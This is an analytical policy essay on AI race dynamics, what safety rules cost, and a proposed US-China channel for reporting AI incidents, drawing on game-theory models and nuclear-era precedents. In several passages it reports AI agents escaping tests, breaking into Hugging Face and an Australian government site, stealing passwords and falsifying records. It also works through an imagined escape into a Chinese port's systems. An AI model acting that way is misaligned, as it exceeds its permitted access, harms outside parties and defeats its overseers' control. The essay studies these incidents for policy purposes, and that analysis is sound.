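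Sacks objects to new rules for a different reason. He argues that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he suspects companies calling for regulation of wanting to hold back newer competitors and limit their exposure to lawsuits. That suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can comply more easily. But slowing down voluntarily does not address structural risk, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not.

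Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that the case for delaying regulation depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three. The evidence on the first two is mixed, and whether the third holds depends partly on what a government fears most.

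### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

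Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while another has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.2. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.3 and 0.4. The less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

How much safety a team chooses depends on how much it minds a rival winning. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

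In the basic version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and it values winning *se* more than a rival's victory. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* equal teams. Teams keep cutting safety until the expected gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*. This gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

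With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity, *e*, reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. A higher μ, which means teams differ more in skill, also reduces the risk because skimping on safety is then less likely to change who wins.

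Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information can increase the risk. With two bitter rivals and μ = 2, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if both know each other's as well. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

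Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they turn out to be far apart, or cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. In their model, open information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless a small lead in performance is nearly enough to decide the race.

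In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams choose their safety levels at once, so it does not cover a country that adopts strict rules first. Its assumptions still allow a rough calculation for two bitter rivals with μ = 1. If one publicly commits to complete safety and the other believes it, the other's best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it is now likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster.

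Because of its commitment, the careful team wins only a third of the time instead of half. But its chance of ending up with a successful AI rises from 25 to 33 percent, since its wins no longer end in disaster, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 percent. If cutting corners matters much more than skill, however, the commitment lowers the team's chance of a successful AI. With μ = 0.2, the team would win less than 3 percent of the time, so that chance would fall from 5 percent to less than 3 percent.

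*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can use a new technology at once or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. In this model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind cuts corners on safety in the hope of overtaking the leader, so the shared risk can be higher when the leader is narrowly ahead than when the two are level.

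Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose by making states more willing to use dangerous systems. Suppose two states avoid a new system because it has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and use an older one with a 5 percent chance. If researchers halve the new system's risk, both states may start using it, which would triple the risk they run from 5 to 15 percent. These percentages are invented to illustrate the mechanism, which resembles drivers going faster because their cars have better brakes.

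The models show how competition can reduce safety, but not how much it does so in reality. They assume that precautions slow a team down, and they leave out customers, courts and governments that can impose rules on every domestic company. Expert opinion gives a rough sense of scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they put the chance that competition between developers or states would lead to catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent if nobody took additional measures, and at between 5 and 10 percent with practical measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second is much more likely than the first.

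### How a more careful country could win

Jackson thinks the race continues after someone has built the most advanced AI, because the benefits build up over years as people use the technology. Accidents reduce those benefits, so a country that starts later could end up ahead if it has fewer accidents or recovers from them faster.

Jackson illustrates this with a rival whose accident costs are 5 percent lower than the leader's. To use invented numbers, suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and accidents and disruption cost the leader 95 and the rival 90.25. The leader then gains 5 a year and the rival gains 9.75. If the leader starts two years earlier, the rival's total gain overtakes the leader's about 4.1 years after the leader began.

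This result depends heavily on costs being nearly as large as benefits, as the same calculation with lower costs shows.

| Leader's yearly costs (benefits are 100) | Leader's yearly gain | Rival's yearly gain, with costs 5% lower | Years until the rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | 4.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 162 |

If accidents cost only a fifth of what AI brings in, a rival with 5 percent lower accident costs gains almost nothing against a two-year head start. If costs exceed benefits, the same advantage is decisive. With yearly benefits of 100 and costs of 103, the leader loses 3 a year while the rival gains 2.15, so the rival is ahead from the day it starts. Jackson also expects resilience to become more valuable as accidents become more severe. Harm from AI so far has been modest, so the present is closer to the bottom of the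 table, where accidents cost little relative to benefits.

The calculation also assumes that resilience costs nothing and that a head start brings no lasting advantage. If the precautions cost 3 a year, the rival in the first row gains only 6.75 and needs 7.7 years to overtake. If the head start raised the leader's yearly benefits by 5 percent at no extra cost, the leader would gain 10 and the rival would never catch up.

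Jackson also argues that starting later need not leave a country permanently behind, because followers can learn from the leader's mistakes and do not have to repay the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that American companies spend on development. Companies that use AI also have room to improve. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, only one in five had mature rules for managing autonomous agents. Jackson's argument applies best to measures that make society more resilient, such as manual backups and limits on agents' access, which need not delay the development of a new model.

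The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, makes a more political argument in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). It calls risk management "a prerequisite" for progress because a disaster could turn the public against AI, as happened with nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

The nuclear comparison is only partly convincing. American utilities began cancelling reactors several years before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected. France kept building reactors after the accident.

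Self-driving cars provide a closer parallel. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permit to operate without drivers, partly because regulators believed that Cruise had withheld information about the accident. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. The accident and Cruise's poor handling of it ended a leading company's robotaxi business, but its main competitor, Waymo, which is also American, kept operating and expanded.

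CNAS recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead the federal government's work on AI risks, with enough money to do so. Officials would plan for particular emergencies, hold regular exercises with companies, and review incidents afterwards. They would also draft a plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. CNAS does not call for heavy regulation, and almost none of what it recommends would slow a developer down, so even someone who fully accepts Cruz's argument has little reason to object.

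### What precautions cost

Abiri collects evidence from other industries that regulation does not have to hold back innovation. Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug. After Congress let the agency charge companies fees and set deadlines, the median eventually fell to about 9.9 months. British financial firms that tested new products under a regulator's supervision raised about 15 percent more money.

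This evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. The drug figures show that a well-staffed reviewer is faster than an understaffed one, but they don't show that review is faster than no review. The British regulator chose which firms to admit, and this selection may explain part of their success. Abiri cites a survey in which investors said they wanted clearer rules, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI. Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

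China's own rules have delayed its AI developers, contrary to the claim that they face no constraints. In 2023, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Later models often passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit. A new rule can therefore cause much longer delays in its first year than afterwards.

There are few direct estimates of what AI laws cost companies. In 2021 the European Commission expected the AI Act's requirements for a typical high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, to cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Together, these costs are 5 to 9 percent of the value of a €170,000 system. The figures do not cover frontier models, whose developers are much larger. If audits, reports and extra staff cost a frontier developer $50 million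 a year, that would be 5 percent of a $1 billion development budget but 0.5 percent of a $10 billion one. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for the biggest companies.

Time matters more, and safety measures vary widely in how much they take. Companies can publish safety plans, report incidents and monitor their agents while development continues. Requiring approval before release adds a delay. If a country's best model is six months ahead, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of that lead and a 90-day review uses up half. But a review at release delays customers more than researchers, who can work on the next model in the meantime. A halt in training slows research more, although the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's planned six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

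A precaution can also make a model less capable. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so K3.1 Pro still kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

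The lower score does not seem to have hurt Kimi's position. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on December 3 Kimi led all models with published weights on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This example covers only one model and one kind of precaution, which was aimed at misuse rather than accidents. A military that wanted a model for cyberattacks would also see the lower score as a real loss. Still, a leading Chinese developer accepted a lower score for the sake of safety, even though a pure race would have discouraged it.

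Some safety research makes models more useful. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to make them more truthful and less harmful. People preferred the answers of one of these models to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training made the models slightly worse on some standard tests, but companies went on to use this kind of training to build chatbots.

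### How long does a lead last?

A small delay matters most if a short lead can become permanent. Abiri concludes that AI advantages last months, not years, citing results from a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's advantage there over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although American companies had far more money and computing power.

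At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones on public tests. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. This gap gives the United States some room for caution, because a month of testing does not reduce the number of chips it has. It also lets American companies run more copies of a model and more experiments after testing.

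Chinese companies have also kept up partly by learning from American models. US security agencies have accused six of them of large-scale distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, slower American progress would also slow China's, as The Conversation argues. A lead is also worth less if rivals can copy the leader's advances within months. But Chinese developers also do original research, so China wouldn't necessarily stop if the United States did.

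The past may be a poor guide if AI takes over most AI research, and it already does a growing share of that work at the leading companies. A country whose models improve their successors could turn a lead of months into one that keeps growing, and its larger supply of chips would help. Abiri's figures cannot rule this out, because they come from a period when people did most of the research. But automated research would also make an accident more dangerous, since a fault in a model that helps build others could spread to its successors before anyone noticed.

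### The assumptions that decide the matter

A precaution takes time, but it can also save time by preventing an accident. Suppose a safety test delays a developer by a month, and a serious accident would set the developer back a year through investigations, repairs and new restrictions. The test saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than about 8 percentage points. Few single tests could lower the chance that much. Monitoring is easier to justify. If it takes half a day of work, it needs to lower the chance of a one-year setback by only about 0.14 percentage points.

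Smaller accidents justify less precaution. After a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A precaution that takes a month would use more time than it saved by preventing an 11-day stoppage, but half a day of extra work would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a stoppage by about 5 percentage points. These calculations leave out harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face and the Australian government, neither of which is a rival of the United States. Counting that harm would justify more precautions.

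The choice is harder for rules that would give up a significant part of a lead. Suppose such a rule raised the chance of losing a decisive race by 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 point. It would be worth adopting only if the catastrophe were more than twice as bad as losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only a government with an enmity below 0.5 would accept the rule.

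Hegseth and Vance appear to think that losing the AI race would be very harmful. Someone who expected China to remain a competitor after winning, much as the United States has been for China, would think it less harmful. Better data on compliance costs or accident rates would not resolve that disagreement. But the disagreement matters only for measures that slow a country down, and incident reporting, monitoring, limits on agents' access and emergency exercises mostly do not.

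## Can rival states help each other avoid accidents?

A country can control its own developers' agents well and still suffer when a rival's agents break into its systems by accident. It might also mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Rivals such as the United States and China therefore have reason to warn each other quickly. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. By early December neither had said publicly what would count as an incident or who would staff the channel. Earlier arrangements for nuclear weapons, warships and reactors suggest that warnings can prevent some misunderstandings, but governments are often least willing to talk when relations are worst.

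### How an accident could look like an attack

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, it drew a rebuke from a close ally. The same accident between rivals could be more dangerous. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how the US or China could convince the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The victim would see an intruder that came from foreign servers, stole passwords and perhaps falsified records, as some of the July agents did. The two governments spy on each other's networks, so the victim would have good reason to suspect the other's hackers.

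In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that an AI system's false alarm could also lead to escalation, because governments may have little time to tell a technical failure from a hostile act. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

A chatbot's error may have nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study the ship. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon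 declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

If the account is right, one careful reader prevented a confrontation between two nuclear powers. A hotline would have helped only if American officers had been willing to ask China about the ship before boarding it.

The two governments had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, before CNN published the story on September 18, and neither has linked the incident channel to the ship. The commentary nevertheless suggests that the story led to the channel, because negotiators discussed AI two days after it was published.

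### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US export controls on chips.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on a limit for AI. But the statement doesn't cover the information humans use to make those decisions. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still count as being in control.

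Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Sun wants the two countries to agree on more detailed limits and ways of assessing the risk, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

The Geneva talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames their staffing, since both sides had sent diplomats and security officials rather than institutions that could evaluate frontier models. Geopolitechs adds that the new administration was lukewarm about the talks and cared more about controlling chips.

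Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said on May 19 that they had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but the White House made no matching announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor.

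On September 20, Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led talks in New York. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

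Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "SI", for Super Intelligence. In both, the countries establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, promise another exchange by or in November, and agree to set up a channel for incidents. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

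One advantage of negotiating about AI in trade talks is that Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva largely lacked. But either government could hold up safety work to win concessions on tariffs, and Asia Society points out that the Treasury has a small staff and little experience with AI.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

In a November 10 speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

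Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

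The understanding is broader than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), issued the same day, promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI.

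Human involvement alone would not have prevented the near miss with the cargo ship, because people had read the chatbot's report and acted on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

The officials' dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, so the September texts are still the best source on what the governments have agreed about the channel.

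### What the channel still lacks

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger a notice or what should happen after one.

Experts disagree about what would trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice, but Chan's probably would not have.

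The September proposal to report threats to national security leaves even more to judgement. According to Huxiu, the main dispute is over who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, because China doesn't want the United States to decide that alone.

Staffing is difficult because few officials have both technical knowledge and power, a problem Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but it cannot give developers orders. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China also lacks an evaluator of frontier models with clear authority.

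The governments also haven't said how companies would report into the channel. No US federal law requires a developer to report an AI incident. China's four-hour rule for serious cybersecurity incidents, by contrast, might give its government early notice of some accidents. A rival might be much less forgiving than Australia of a seven-week delay like OpenAI's.

### Proposals from both countries

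The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, has made the most detailed proposals. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum that would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information about incidents and each country's rules, set procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee specialised subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity experts. Existing defence channels would handle accidents with military AI in the physical world.

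A related IAPS proposal, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, focuses on the notices. It defines an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. It might also exclude the July attack, which endangered property but hardly required a large-scale response, so the governments would need a lower threshold to hear about similar accidents.

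Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary and limited to technical facts. Staff would use it for routine exchanges so that it works in an emergency. They suggest that the State Department could run the American side with CAISI's help, since the department already hosts a centre that exchanges notices about nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes often interrupt military contacts.

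They also explain that existing lines are unsuitable because the defence telephone link between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The July intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about that long.

Chinese experts generally support cooperation but attach conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets out three, according to *Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Exchanges must be reciprocal, and China would not accept assessments or compliance rules defined by the United States alone. Discussions must be limited to serious risks, so that safety does not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI or scientific exchange. Other countries, including poorer ones, must also have a say in how the world governs AI.

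The IAPS channel would meet the first two conditions fairly well because it is voluntary and narrow. It would start with only two countries, which conflicts with the third condition, but Elmgren and Koh would allow more to join later.

Xiao wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Talks do not seem to strictly depend on this, since the September talks went ahead 12 days after US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, and the Shenzhen meeting took place three days after the United States tightened its chip rules. Xiao also suggests that, as a modest first step, each government name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

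### An imagined incident

Suppose a group of AI agents escapes during testing at an American company and breaks into the software that schedules cranes at a Chinese port. The company's monitoring system raises an alarm, and staff stop the agents, find the port's network addresses in the logs and call CAISI. CAISI's engineers check the logs and confirm that the activity has stopped.

The State Department then sends China's foreign ministry a short notice in an agreed format. It covers which systems the agents entered and when, what they took or changed, and whom to call, but not how the company trained the model. Engineers at the Cyberspace Administration warn the port, whose staff change their passwords and look for any code the agents left running. They report two more affected systems, and the Americans search their records for others. A few weeks later, technical staff from both countries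 review what went wrong.

This depends on the company noticing the intrusion before the port does. If the company took eight days, as OpenAI did in July, the port would probably discover the intrusion before any notice arrived. The channel should therefore also allow questions, so that China could ask whether the activity came from an American test. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution (deciding who is responsible) out of the channel. That makes sense for accusations, but a government should be able to admit that its own country's AI agents are responsible, because that is the most useful thing the other side could learn.

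The notice also has to be believable, since a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the United States to send a notice after 90 percent of accidents and a false one after 30 percent of attacks. A notice would then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 75 percent. If it came with evidence they expected to receive after only 5 percent of attacks, such as a full list of stolen passwords, the estimate would rise to about 95 percent.

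Without a notice, the same figures would give an intrusion only a 12.5 percent chance of being an accident. That conclusion would be dangerous if the company had not told the US government about the accident. A channel can therefore make matters worse if the other side overestimates how much a government knows about its own developers.

This matters to a dispute about when to start. Triolo thinks both countries first need laws that make major AI companies report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh would start now and improve domestic reporting at the same time, because waiting could take too long. Starting early seems reasonable if each side tells the other which incidents its companies must report, so that neither concludes too much from a lack of reports.

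### What earlier agreements achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The hotline carried text rather than speech, to reduce misunderstandings, and operators tested it every hour. It proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that US aircraft flying towards the area were only going to investigate.

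The hotline between Washington and Beijing has a worse record. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. The equipment was available both times, so better technology would not have solved the problem.

A 1971 US-Soviet agreement is the closest precedent for the proposed AI notices. Each government had to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It also had to do so if its warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk. Each government had to judge for itself whether an event met these conditions, as it would under most proposals for AI.

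In November 1979, a training scenario in US warning computers looked like a Soviet missile attack. American officers soon recognised the error, but the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Jimmy Carter an alarmed complaint after the press reported the incident. A duty to notify is less useful when the two sides judge the danger differently.

American and Soviet ships often harassed each other and sometimes collided before the two countries signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. The agreement changed what crews did as well as what governments told each other. It barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and naval officers met every year to discuss violations. In 1985 US navy secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations during part of that period may also have helped.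 The agreement could not stop deliberate acts, such as the Soviet bumping of two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

Xiao has suggested a similar approach for AI, using voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. A list might rule out testing agents on networks connected to the other country's hospitals or power grid.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce it until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of a reactor accident if radiation could harm people in another country. This requirement has not always been effective. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. Governments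 have even less reason to admit an AI accident if the affected country may never detect it.

Godek and Elmgren use the military maritime talks between the United States and China as their main model. The two countries set up these talks in 1998 to make encounters between their ships and aircraft safer. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024.

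Naval safety rules change slowly, so the maritime talks could survive a 20-month gap. A gap that long would do much more damage to an AI channel, because shared definitions and tests would quickly become outdated. The maritime talks did restart, and Global Times (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai in November 2026, the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Another military group had met in Washington earlier that month to discuss crisis communication.

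This history cannot show how many conflicts the agreements prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The evidence is fairly good for regular contact between specialists and much weaker for a hotline that officials use only in a crisis. Given China's record, it would also be unwise to rely on the channel when relations break down over another issue, such as Taiwan.

### Which safety knowledge can rivals share?

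In the early 1960s, American officials openly described the electronic locks that prevented unauthorised use of US nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that the details would reveal too much about American weapons. Governments can often share the idea behind a safeguard even when its design is too sensitive to disclose.

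Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warned that cooperating with a rival on AI safety research could advance harmful capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They considered shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements to be among the more suitable subjects for cooperation. States could use the same three dangers to assess which kinds of knowledge to cover in a dialogue about incidents.

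| Knowledge | Example | Danger of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and procedures | Severity levels, notice forms, joint exercises | Very small |
| Lessons from accidents | Agents can use a shared software service to exchange messages | Small, if the report leaves out the model's abilities |
| Testing methods | How to isolate a test, how many agents to run together | Usually small |
| Test contents and results | Particular hacking tasks and a model's scores on them | Large, because they show which attacks are possible |
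| Training methods for safety | Ways to make a model follow instructions | Uncertain, because they can also make it more useful |
| Unrepaired software flaws | A weakness that agents found in a common program | Large until someone repairs it |

Under the executive order of June 2026, US officials are developing a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. Asia Society says that publishing the benchmark's thresholds could reveal information about American cyber operations.

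Even an honest incident report may reveal something valuable to a rival. To explain the July attack fully, OpenAI had to mention an unreleased research model. Learning of such a model could lead a close rival to cut back on safety, and shared safeguards could make both militaries more willing to use risky systems, as some models of AI races predict.

Experts disagree about where to begin. Asia Society considers cyber issues particularly sensitive because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and stealing its technology. It sees biological and nuclear misuse as more promising, since neither government wants terrorists to gain these abilities. Xiao would begin with both cyber and biological misuse, and thinks child protection and employment may be the least sensitive subjects. Of these subjects, only cyber has much to do with agents that escape from a test. For such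 failures, Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, incident reporting and release practices.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri wants the US and Chinese governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would go well beyond sharing information, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which McGuire thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks talks could help each side understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, which lowers the chance that rivals misread each other.

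The accusations of distillation also make it harder to share information. Full transcripts of an accident would help the other country's investigators, but its companies could also use them to train their own models. Published models could partly solve this problem. Researchers in both countries could run the same Chinese open-weight model, try to reproduce the failure and compare safeguards, without either country giving the other access to its unreleased systems. A weaker model might not reproduce the failure, but if it did, each country could check the findings itself.

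## Should a state slow down, or force its rivals to?

Developers need time to apply lessons from accidents. A government could try to give them more time by slowing its own companies, agreeing on limits with its rivals, holding the rivals back or threatening to sabotage them. Another proposal would replace competing companies with a single national project. Some of these strategies would make a serious accident less likely, but others might mainly change which country has the accident.

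### Slowing down without a treaty

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, find three claims behind the statement: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and being able to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger.

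The employees turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws nevertheless urged the companies to agree immediately on a common pace.

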